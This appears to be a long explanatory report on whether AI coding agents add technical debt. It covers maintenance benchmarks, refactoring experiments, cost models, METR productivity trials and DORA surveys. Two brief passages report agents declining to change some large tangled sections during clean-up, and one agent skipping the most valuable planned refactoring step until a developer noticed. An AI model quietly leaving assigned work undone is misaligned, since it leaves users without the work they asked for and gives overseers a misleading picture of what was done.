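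This doesn't explain CodeThread, where the inherited code also had to pass existing tests and most models still did worse. One likely reason is that the agent in CodeThread rewrites the same functions that the next task concerns. In SWE-Maintain, about a quarter of the later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones, so subtle differences in behaviour were less likely to matter. Another possibility is that the original human code and its fix were in the models' training data, which would make the human version easier to work with. That could affect both benchmarks, but SWE-bench tasks are especially well known.

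The length of the work also differs. Participants in the human trial made one change, which took two or three hours, to an application small enough to read in full. The agents in SWE-Maintain made up to three changes, and the gap in solving the new task grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but separate benchmarks test whether the decline continues over many rounds.

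The models also span almost two years. The assistants in the human trial date from late 2024, the CodeThread models came later, and SWE-Maintain used models from 2026 that are still behind those in use in December 2026. Better models won't necessarily shrink the gap immediately, because the score of a model that solves few tasks to begin with can't drop by much. In SWE-Maintain, the gap averaged 6.1 points with GPT-5.6-Luna and 5.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved fewer tasks. But if the gap comes mainly from earlier tasks that agents got wrong, it should become small once agents get nearly all of them right.

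None of these experiments had people extend code that agents wrote by themselves. Patel and colleagues considered this comparison but decided it would require too many developers. Results with people could differ from those with agents, because a person may spot a fault in the existing code that an agent would copy, or may struggle with a long file that an agent reads in seconds.

Developers may also understand code less well when an agent writes it for them. The human trial could not measure this because everyone in its second phase was new to the code, whereas in most teams the author of a feature often makes the next change and remembers how the code works. Oertel (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared how well 35 students, academics and developers understood code they had written themselves and code they had generated by prompting a model. On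 code they had written, they finished the comprehension task 20 percent faster on average and found 11 percent more mutations, which are small changes deliberately made to the code. People who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Copilot halved the time participants needed for a task in an existing codebase but did not improve their understanding of the codebase. This is weaker evidence of lost understanding, because participants did not clearly understand less with Copilot than without it.

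## What happens when agents maintain code over many rounds

The last of the four premises is that cheaper maintenance by agents does not cancel the cost of the technical debt they leave. Many people who use agents disagree. They argue that if an agent can read a 4,000-line file in seconds and change it for a few cents, nobody needs to care how tidy the file is. This holds over the life of a program only if agents can keep changing the code successfully as it ages, and if maintenance becomes cheap enough to offset the extra code. So far, there is better evidence on the price of single changes than on agents' ability to keep a program working over many rounds.

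### Agents that extend their own programs

SWE-Maintain followed agents through only three changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) followed them through as many as eight. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, an agent writes a program from scratch to meet a specification. At each later one, a fresh session of the same agent receives a new specification and the code so far.

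In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add more programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version has to undo those assumptions to support a second language. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design. It never sees the tests.

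Orlanski and colleagues scored the code at every checkpoint with two measures. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function *f* has a mass:

mass(*f*) = cyclomatic complexity of *f* × √(lines of code in *f*)

erosion = mass of all functions with cyclomatic complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one big function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The program also has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4, 25 lines and a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Erosion is the big function's share of the total mass, 200 / 400 = 0.5. If an agent adds the next feature to the big function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, its mass becomes 30 × √144 = 360 and erosion rises to 360 / 560 = 0.64.

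Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

A set of 137 rules defines the wasteful patterns, such as naming a value the program uses only once. Both measures are proportions, so a program doesn't score worse merely because it has grown.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In one run, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options.

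The agents also had trouble keeping their programs correct. None of the 15 models in the paper completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint includes the tests from all earlier ones, so an early fault that the agent never repairs makes it fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the new specification at 28.1 percent of checkpoints, and the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows outright, at 66.8 percent.

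Across models, the pass rate for core tests fell from 64.6 percent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 percent at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. This looks like an effect of technical debt, but the experiment can't establish that. Later specifications may simply be harder, and a larger program costs more to read even when its code is clean. Running the same late checkpoints from well-structured code would separate these causes, but Orlanski and colleagues didn't do that.

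### How human projects compare

To compare agents with human developers, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 commits each. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in the latest versions of the human projects. Popular projects were no cleaner than less popular ones. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were as verbose as the average agent program.

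Erosion also grew about five times faster in the agents' code than in the human projects, and verbosity grew nearly seven times faster. These ratios deserve little weight, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a program that is only hours old. That can shift the scores a lot, while the same feature would barely change them in a framework with a million lines. The finding that erosion rose in only 53 percent of the human histories is more informative. But most of those projects were well past the stage that the agents' programs were in, and people's first few weeks of work on a new program might look worse than their later work.

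The verbosity rules may also be somewhat unfair to agents, since Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on wasteful code they had observed and on complaints from social media. Erosion is based on a standard metric and shows nearly as large a gap, so bias in the rules probably doesn't account for most of the difference.

### Prompts and newer models

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told agents to solve the problem but gave no advice about code quality. They also tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan first. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But code still usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as before. Of the three models tested, only GPT-5.4 ended with cleaner code than it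 started with.

The tidier code didn't work any better. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2 percent of checkpoints, down from 14.8 percent without it, and the rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the three models. If erosion were the main reason agents fail later checkpoints, cutting it by more than half should have helped. The prompt may have hidden a benefit by distracting the agents from the specification, or eight checkpoints may be too few for a benefit to appear.

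By November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, included much newer models. The table compares some of them with two models from the paper. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | All tests passed | New tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 | $2.53 |
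| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
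| Human repositories | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

The top score has barely risen. GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 32 of the 196 checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 did so at 29. This is surprising, given how much models improved on other coding tasks in 2026. Part of the reason may be that some hidden tests check details that no reader would infer from the specification.

Verbosity has improved far more. GPT-6 Astra's score at extra high effort is half that of GPT-5.5 and slightly better than the human average. The leaderboard's data has some problem, though, because its figures for wasteful lines are several times higher than the verbosity totals that should include them. Erosion hasn't improved in the same way between generations. Higher effort lowers it considerably for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but costs three to four times as much per checkpoint. At medium effort, the code is about as eroded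 as what Opus 4.5 wrote.

### Agents that take over existing projects

Most maintenance work is on programs that other people started. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work, using 100 pairs of versions from the histories of 68 Python projects. The later version in each pair came an average of 233 days and 71 commits after the earlier one. An agent starts from the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. The 233 days refer to project history, not how long the agents ran (Skylenage, *SWE-CI* dataset page).

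The score for a round, *a*, is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agent has closed. If the code now passes fewer tests than it did at the beginning, *a* is negative and equals the share of the original passing tests lost. EvoScore averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight:

EvoScore = Σ γ^*i* *a*ᵢ / Σ γ^*i*, with γ ≥ 1

For example, suppose the earlier version passes 60 tests and the later one passes 100. An agent's code passes 80 tests after the first round, 50 after the second because the agent broke something, and 100 after the third. Its scores are 20/40 = 0.5, −10/60 = −0.17 and 40/40 = 1. With γ = 1 they average 0.44, and with γ = 2 the weighted average is 0.60 because later rounds count for more.

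Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Newer models always beat older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5 also did well. Most models still finished fewer than half of the tasks.

Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. These rates make agents look worse than they would be in ordinary use. The instructions forbade both agents to run tests, so the programmer had no way to catch a regression before handing over its work. A regression also counted even if the programmer fixed it in the next round.

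It is also unclear whether breakage got worse as the work went on. Regressions became more frequent over the rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the easy requirements simply came first. The benchmark has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code on completed tasks with the developers' own later version. All 20 models scored worse than the developers on the maintainability index, which combines cyclomatic complexity with other measures, although 15 scored better on a checker of naming and layout. All 20 also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues interpret the extra human lines as investment in better structure. Some may be, but the developers also did seven or eight months of work that the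 tests may not cover, while the agents only had to make the tests pass. The line counts are still evidence against the idea that agents always write more code than people.

### What messy code costs an agent

None of these benchmarks measures how much messy code hinders agents, because the agents never attempt the same task on a clean copy. Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs of clean and messy codebases allow that comparison. The agent passed 91.3 percent of hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1 percent on the messier ones. Both scores are high, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference in success.

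The 7 to 8 percent reduction in tokens on cleaner code is an average over very different results. On tasks that spanned several modules, Trivedi and Schmitt found that the agent read 10.7 percent fewer tokens on the cleaner version and returned about half as often to files it had already edited. On tasks centred on one very complicated function or class, it read 1.8 percent more. Individual tasks ranged from 47 percent fewer tokens to 44 percent more, and the agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in only 16 of 27. On six control tasks in code that was identical in both versions, the agent still read 3.8 percent more on the "cleaner" side, so much of any small difference is noise.

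Two examples suggest which kinds of clean-up help. In a library for inspecting Java programs, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper, and it read 35 percent fewer tokens. In a system for launching computing jobs, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent read 8 percent more tokens because it had more places to look.

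In *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks found a far larger effect. Agents, mainly Claude Code, had written the developer's entire application of about 150,000 lines, and the developer had read almost none of it. All the code for storing and fetching data had ended up in one 17,155-line file, with the same request code repeated in every query.

The experiment used the fact that a fresh agent has no memory of earlier attempts:

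1. Have an agent add a small feature, record the tokens it uses, and throw the change away.
2. Apply one step of a refactoring plan.
3. Have a fresh agent add the same feature again, and repeat until the plan is complete.

| Stage | Lines in the data code | Lines in its largest file | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 | 1,705 | 342 |
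| After step 6 (repeated code extracted) | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 | 2,036 | 1,353 |
| After step 12 (first files split off) | 16,550 | 9,269 | 104,080 | 2,050 | 490 |
| After step 15 (storage code fully split) | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 | 2,113 | 454 |

Input tokens fell by 83 percent, but the amount of code fell by only 3 percent. The agent saved tokens because it could find and read just the few files it needed. The early steps, which extracted repeated code, saved no tokens by themselves, although the developer believes they made the later split possible. Tasks did not get faster, perhaps because an overgrown build cache slowed the tests.

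The refactoring used at most 5 million tokens. At a saving of 132,204 tokens per change, it would pay for itself within about 38 similar changes if every token cost the same. The saving was small in money terms, about 40 cents per change. The agent ran only once at each stage and reported its own reading, so the figures are rough, but the final drop is much too large to be noise.

An extreme file therefore makes an agent use many more tokens, while ordinary untidiness adds few. Someone who pays only for tokens could reasonably ignore most code checker warnings but still insist that files stay small and easy to find.

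### How far upkeep has to fall

Token prices leave out the hours people spend on maintenance. James Shore, a software consultant, models these hours in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*. He assumes, as an illustrative guess, that each month of writing code creates 10 days of maintenance over the following year and 5 days in each year after that. He doesn't count new features as maintenance, so his definition is narrower than Lehman's.

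Under those assumptions, a new team spends all its time on new code in the first month. Maintenance then builds up until it takes more than half the team's time after 31 months. Suppose the team adopts an agent after 36 months, when about 45 percent of its time is left for new code, and the agent doubles how much code the team writes in that time. Every month of coding now creates this much new upkeep, compared with before:

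new upkeep = output multiple × upkeep per unit of code

| Upkeep per unit | New upkeep per month of coding | Output back to its level at adoption | Output lower than it would have been without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 2 × 2 = 4 times | 5 months | about 8 months |
| Unchanged | 2 × 1 = 2 times | 19 months | about 50 months |
| Halved | 2 × ½ = 1 time | about 45 months | never |

The figures of 5, 19 and 50 months are Shore's, although one graph is labeled 40 months at the point where its lines cross at 50. The two remaining figures come from rerunning the model with 260 working days a year, which also reproduces the 19-month figure.

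In the middle row, the gain is gone once the time left for new code falls from 45 percent to about 23 percent, because 23 percent at double speed yields about as much as 45 percent did before. In the last row, output still declines as it would have anyway, but it stays twice as high. Shore's rule follows from this. To keep the whole gain, a team has to cut upkeep per unit in inverse proportion to output, to half if output doubles and to a third if it triples.

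The rule is stricter than most teams need. "Gone" refers to the monthly rate, and the code written in the earlier, more productive months still exists. In the middle row, by the time monthly output drops below what it would have been without the agent, the team has written about a third more code since adoption than it would have otherwise. A startup that needs customers within two years might gladly accept that. But it is hard to stop using the agent, because the team would work more slowly and still have to maintain the code it has already built up.

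Shore's scenarios also assume that agents speed up writing new code but not maintaining old code, whereas people who dismiss the worry about debt expect agents to speed up maintenance too. Upkeep per unit depends on how much work the code needs and how fast the team does that work. If agents double output and their code needs 1.5 times as much maintenance work, they have to make that work three times as fast to satisfy the rule, since 2 × 1.5 / 3 = 1. If they also halved the upkeep of code written before adoption, the team would immediately get back about 27 percent of its time. Nobody has measured these quantities together in a real project, so the model gives the conditions under which agents would benefit a team in the long run, but we don't know whether those conditions hold.

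### Whether better models will clean up old debt

The most optimistic view is that technical debt will be easier to fix later. Unlike the amount owed on a loan, the work needed to rewrite a messy module falls each time models improve. A team could then let agents write untidy code now and have a much better model tidy it in a year. Cleaning up early might even be a waste, because some of the code will be gone by then.

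Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests whether a model can redesign the live-collaboration system of Proof, a document tool that kept crashing after its launch. Two senior engineers who did the same rewrite scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. The task required rethinking the architecture, a kind of clean-up that people used to assume agents would remain unable to do. However, the benchmark covers only one codebase, and each model was told that a redesign was needed.

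Clean-up is already cheap. At the prices in the Thoughtworks article, 5 million tokens cost $15 to $75, depending on how many were output, and the agent worked unattended for most of the eight hours. In the three codebases that agents cleaned up for Trivedi and Schmitt, static-analysis warnings fell by 72 to 88 percent while the tests kept passing. But cognitive complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5 to 9 percent, and the agents declined to change a few of the largest sections of tangled code. They were working through a list of warnings, so they removed the problems that the checker could detect.

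Agents have been worse at recognizing what needs attention. The Thoughtworks developer's normal process included a refactoring step, but Claude Code never used it to deal with the 17,155-line file. When the developer directed it to the file, the agent proposed a plan that closely followed the hints in the prompt, then skipped the most valuable step until the developer noticed.

Newer models write better code when they make single changes. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports how often models produce a solution that both works and meets standards for code quality, such as avoiding bloat and following the project's own practices. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 18.1 percent of tasks, and the best models of July 2026, including Claude Opus 5, did so on 34.7 percent. Opus 5 produced working solutions on 62.1 percent of tasks, so a little under half of its working solutions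 fell short on quality. Projects that rely on such a model are still adding debt, even if later models do better.

Waiting to fix the code leaves users with its faults. Proof repeatedly crashed and locked people out of important documents before anyone rewrote it. A later model also needs some record of what the program is supposed to do. If tests cover little of the code and nobody has read it, an agent tidying it can't tell a deliberate special case from an old mistake, so it may remove the special case or preserve the mistake.

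## What randomized productivity trials can and cannot show

Whether agents are worth using over the life of a program depends partly on how much time they save when developers first write the code. Randomized trials are the best way to measure that saving because they assign AI use at random, so the result doesn't depend on who chose to adopt it. But a typical trial only measures time until the developer finishes the task, and most of a program's costs come later.

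### What a trial measures

Researchers can randomize developers, so that some use AI for everything and others not at all. They can also randomize tasks, so that each developer uses AI on some tasks and not on others. Randomizing tasks compares developers with themselves, which removes differences in skill and requires fewer people. The usual result is the change in average completion time:

change = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

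Suppose a developer adds discount codes to a shop in 90 minutes with AI, and would have needed 120 without it. The trial records a 25 percent reduction in task time. Over the next year, colleagues change that code ten times, and each change takes four minutes longer because the logic is harder to follow than it would have been without AI. They lose 40 minutes, more than the 30 that AI saved, but the trial ended too early to measure that loss.

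Running the same trial for longer wouldn't solve the problem. Tasks done with and without AI change the same codebase, so if AI-written code is hard to work with, it slows later tasks of both kinds. Most of that slowdown then cancels out when the two are compared. Randomizing developers instead of tasks has the same flaw if they share a codebase.

Completion time is also only one measure of productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counts 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants. Individual studies typically used about five.

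### The early Copilot trials

The first trials used small, set tasks. Peng and colleagues (2023) had 95 freelancers write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56 percent faster. A later trial inside a company found a 21 percent speedup, but Borg and colleagues note that it was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for skill and familiarity with the task.

Field experiments, which follow people in their ordinary jobs, mostly found smaller effects. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access to AI raised output by 26 percent on average, mainly among junior developers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a separate analysis in which weekly pull requests rose 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft and about 8 percent at Accenture.

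Counts of output are a poor guide in a debate about bloated code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI can raise these counts by making code wordier or by splitting the same work into more pull requests.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They designed a trial with real tasks and a measure that wordy code couldn't inflate. It involved 16 developers, who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had four steps:

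1. Each developer listed real bug fixes, features and other tasks, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.
3. The developers did the tasks in any order they liked, usually recording their screens.
4. They reported their working time, including any changes that reviewers asked for before merging.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could choose not to use AI on those tasks, so the trial measured the effect of having access to it.

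Chance had made the AI-allowed tasks slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The percentage effect of AI is *e*^β − 1. AI-allowed tasks took 34 percent longer without the adjustment and 19 percent longer with it (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

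The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

The evidence that AI slowed developers down is weaker than the evidence that they misjudged its effect on their speed. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 percent. If effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat of the trial could find that tasks take anywhere from 55 percent less time with AI to 193 percent more. But the developers' estimate of a 20 percent time saving is far outside the original trial's confidence interval, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical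 Worker Productivity* (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is sceptical of figures that large.

### Code quality and reviewing time in the trial

Part of the extra time went into keeping the code up to the projects' standards. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers spent about 9 percent of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. One described doing "a lot of simplifying its code".

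The pull requests seemed about equally good whether or not AI was allowed, though this was a qualitative judgement. After review, developers spent an average of another 15 minutes on tasks where AI was allowed and another 9 minutes on the other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Developers wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI (p = 0.16). This fits the worry that AI bloats code, but the estimate is noisy, and some of the extra lines may be tests or useful additions.

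These developers probably spent extra time preventing much of the maintenance burden that AI might otherwise have caused. A team with lower standards could merge the same suggestions sooner and look more productive when productivity is measured by completion time. Standards can differ widely. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

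### The second METR experiment and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and younger projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them. In these results, a negative figure means that tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

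| Experiment | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither late-2025 result is statistically significant. The two groups' estimates differ by only about one standard error, so there is little reason to think that returning developers gained more than new ones. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes people for nonetheless presenting the 18 percent figure as METR's new finding.

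The main problem is selection, meaning that the people and tasks in the experiment differed systematically from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

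The choice of tasks submitted to an experiment can greatly change the measured saving. In a hypothetical case, a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64 percent. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is zero.

The bias is probably much smaller in practice, since only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent across all submitted tasks and 12 percent on those where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI. This supports METR's concern because it suggests developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most, and they tend to hold those tasks back.

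Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR (2026) believes that the estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speedup, and that AI was helping these developers more by early 2026 than a year before. That seems right overall, but at least one bias could make the estimates too high. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who now depend on language models are slower without them than engineers used to be. If so, part of any measured speedup comes from engineers having lost practice at working without AI.

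Some participants also told METR that their code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, but METR does not say in which direction. If the code was worse with AI, some of the time saved would be lost to later maintenance, while better tests would be a benefit that the time figures leave out.

### A trial that compares two models

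Trials can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

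With a fixed task, participants can't hold back the work that AI would help with most. But the pilot had no group without AI, so 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another. That advantage could be the same whether Opus 4.6 itself helped a lot, a little or not at all.

The pilot also has almost no bearing on maintenance. Participants aimed for a script that ran quickly, and fast code can be harder to read than slow code, as when a developer replaces a simple loop with a specialised routine. Nobody else had to change the script afterwards. A follow-up could ask new developers to add a feature to the finished scripts, which would show whether the newer model also leaves code that is easier to work with.

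### A trial that could answer the long-run question

To measure later costs, researchers would need to randomize whole projects, so that code written with agents and code written without them end up in separate codebases. One design would be:

1. Make 60 copies of a medium-sized application and randomly choose 30 whose developers may use agents.
2. Have each team build the same list of features over a year or more, and record its working hours, AI costs and faults.
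3. Pass the codebases to new developers who don't know which group they came from.
4. Have these developers make the same further changes to every copy, with chance deciding who may use an agent.

Borg and colleagues also handed code to new developers, but after one added feature instead of a year of changes. Randomizing the maintainers' tools as well would separate the condition of the code from the speed of the people working on it. Suppose the average change took this many hours (the numbers are invented):

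| | Maintainer without agent | Maintainer with agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code built without agents | 10 | 5 |
| Code built with agents | 13 | 6 |

Changing the agent-built code would then take 30 percent more work for people without agents and 20 percent more for people with them. A team that used agents throughout would still spend 6 hours on a change instead of 10. Whether the team benefited overall would also depend on the hours it spent in the first year and the price of the agents.

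Giving all the teams the same features to build makes the codebases comparable, but it removes one way agents may add to the maintenance burden. In ordinary work, people with agents also build things they would otherwise have skipped. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, and shows that these can differ widely. A second trial could let teams choose their own features and then weigh the upkeep of any extra ones against their usefulness.

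The trial would need many codebases, because even a hundred later tasks on one badly built copy would mostly measure that copy's flaws rather than the effect of agents. Suppose average maintenance time varies between copies by about 25 percent for reasons unrelated to agents. Researchers would then need about 30 copies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent increase, by the standard formula for comparing two groups. If they used existing projects that varied twice as much, they would need about 118 per group. Sixty developers working 2,000 hours each at $50 an hour, METR's lower rate, would cost $6 million, excluding the cost of the later changes.

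The group without agents would be the hardest to fill. Many developers turned METR down because they would have had to work without AI on half of their tasks, and this trial would ask them to do so for a year. Those who agreed might be unusually sceptical of AI or unusually good without it. Higher pay would help with recruitment, as METR suggests for shorter, more intensive experiments, but people would still have a year in which to quit or break the rules. Even in the first METR trial, where developers knew their screens were being recorded, the researchers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden.

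Researchers should compare projects by their original assignment even if some don't follow it, since dropping those projects would reintroduce selection bias. But this comparison would understate the effect of agents. If agents wrote half the code in the group that was supposed to avoid them, a true increase of 20 percent in later work would show up as only about 9 percent (1.20 / 1.10 ≈ 1.09). Models would also improve during the trial. Letting projects upgrade would reflect normal practice but make it harder to tell which model had caused a problem. Keeping the same model throughout would avoid this, but the results would then describe a model that few people still used.

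Code written before 2021 can partly replace a control group that works without AI. Coppola and colleagues plan to have agents redo work that people did before then, and researchers could pass both versions to new developers, although the human version may be in the agents' training data. To study long-run effects, a more practical trial would let every project use agents but randomize how they are used, for example by requiring human review or regular refactoring in half of the projects. That would not measure the total effect of agents, but developers would have much less reason to refuse.

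## Delivery speed and stability in teams that use AI

There has been no long trial, so the main evidence from inside companies is about delivery, meaning how quickly teams release changes and how often those releases go wrong. Developers who use AI more report faster delivery but more failures. At firms that adopted agents, developers wrote about 30 percent more code, while finished work rose by much less, if at all. Both results suggest that teams are straining to review and release code, but neither shows that the code itself has become more complex.

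### How DORA measures delivery

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has long run a yearly survey of how companies deliver software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) sorts five metrics into two groups. A deployment is a release of changes to the live software.

| Group | Metric | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Lead time for changes | How long does committed code take to reach production? |
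| | Deployment frequency | How often does the organisation release code? |
| | Failed deployment recovery time | How long does it take to restore service after a bad change? |
| Instability | Change fail rate | What percentage of changes degrade the service and need a fix? |
| | Rework rate | What percentage of deployments in the last six months were unplanned fixes for bugs that affected users? |

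Suppose a team deploys 50 times in six months. If four of those deployments break something, its change fail rate is 8 percent. If six are unplanned fixes, its rework rate is 12 percent. In 2025, the median survey answer for both rates was between 8 and 16 percent, and 38 percent of respondents put their change fail rate above 16 percent. These survey figures are respondents' estimates, not counts from deployment records.

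The rework rate captures some of the maintenance burden, since repairs are part of maintenance, but it misses the hours developers spend on planned changes to code that is hard to follow. Instability also depends on testing. It can be low in a team with tangled code that releases twice a year after weeks of manual testing, and high where the code is tidy but nobody tests it. DORA warns that the metrics don't show what caused a team's results.

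### The 2024 and 2025 surveys

In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent higher instability. If the 7.2 percent increase applied directly to change fail rate, a team with a rate of 10 percent would rise to about 10.7 percent.

The 2025 survey ran in June and July and drew nearly 5,000 responses. This time, people with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput. They still reported higher instability, and they also rated the code quality of their main application higher. DORA expressed these effects in standard deviations instead of percentages, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results. Of the ten outcomes, AI adoption had its second-largest effect on instability, after individual effectiveness. All the effects seem to be about 0.2 standard deviations or less. An effect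 of 0.2 would move an average respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

The finding on code quality is weak because DORA's measure of AI adoption included trust in AI. The measure combined how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem, and how much they trusted the quality of its output. People who trust AI's output will tend to think well of code that AI helped to write. The same bias should make them report fewer failures, so the finding on instability is more credible.

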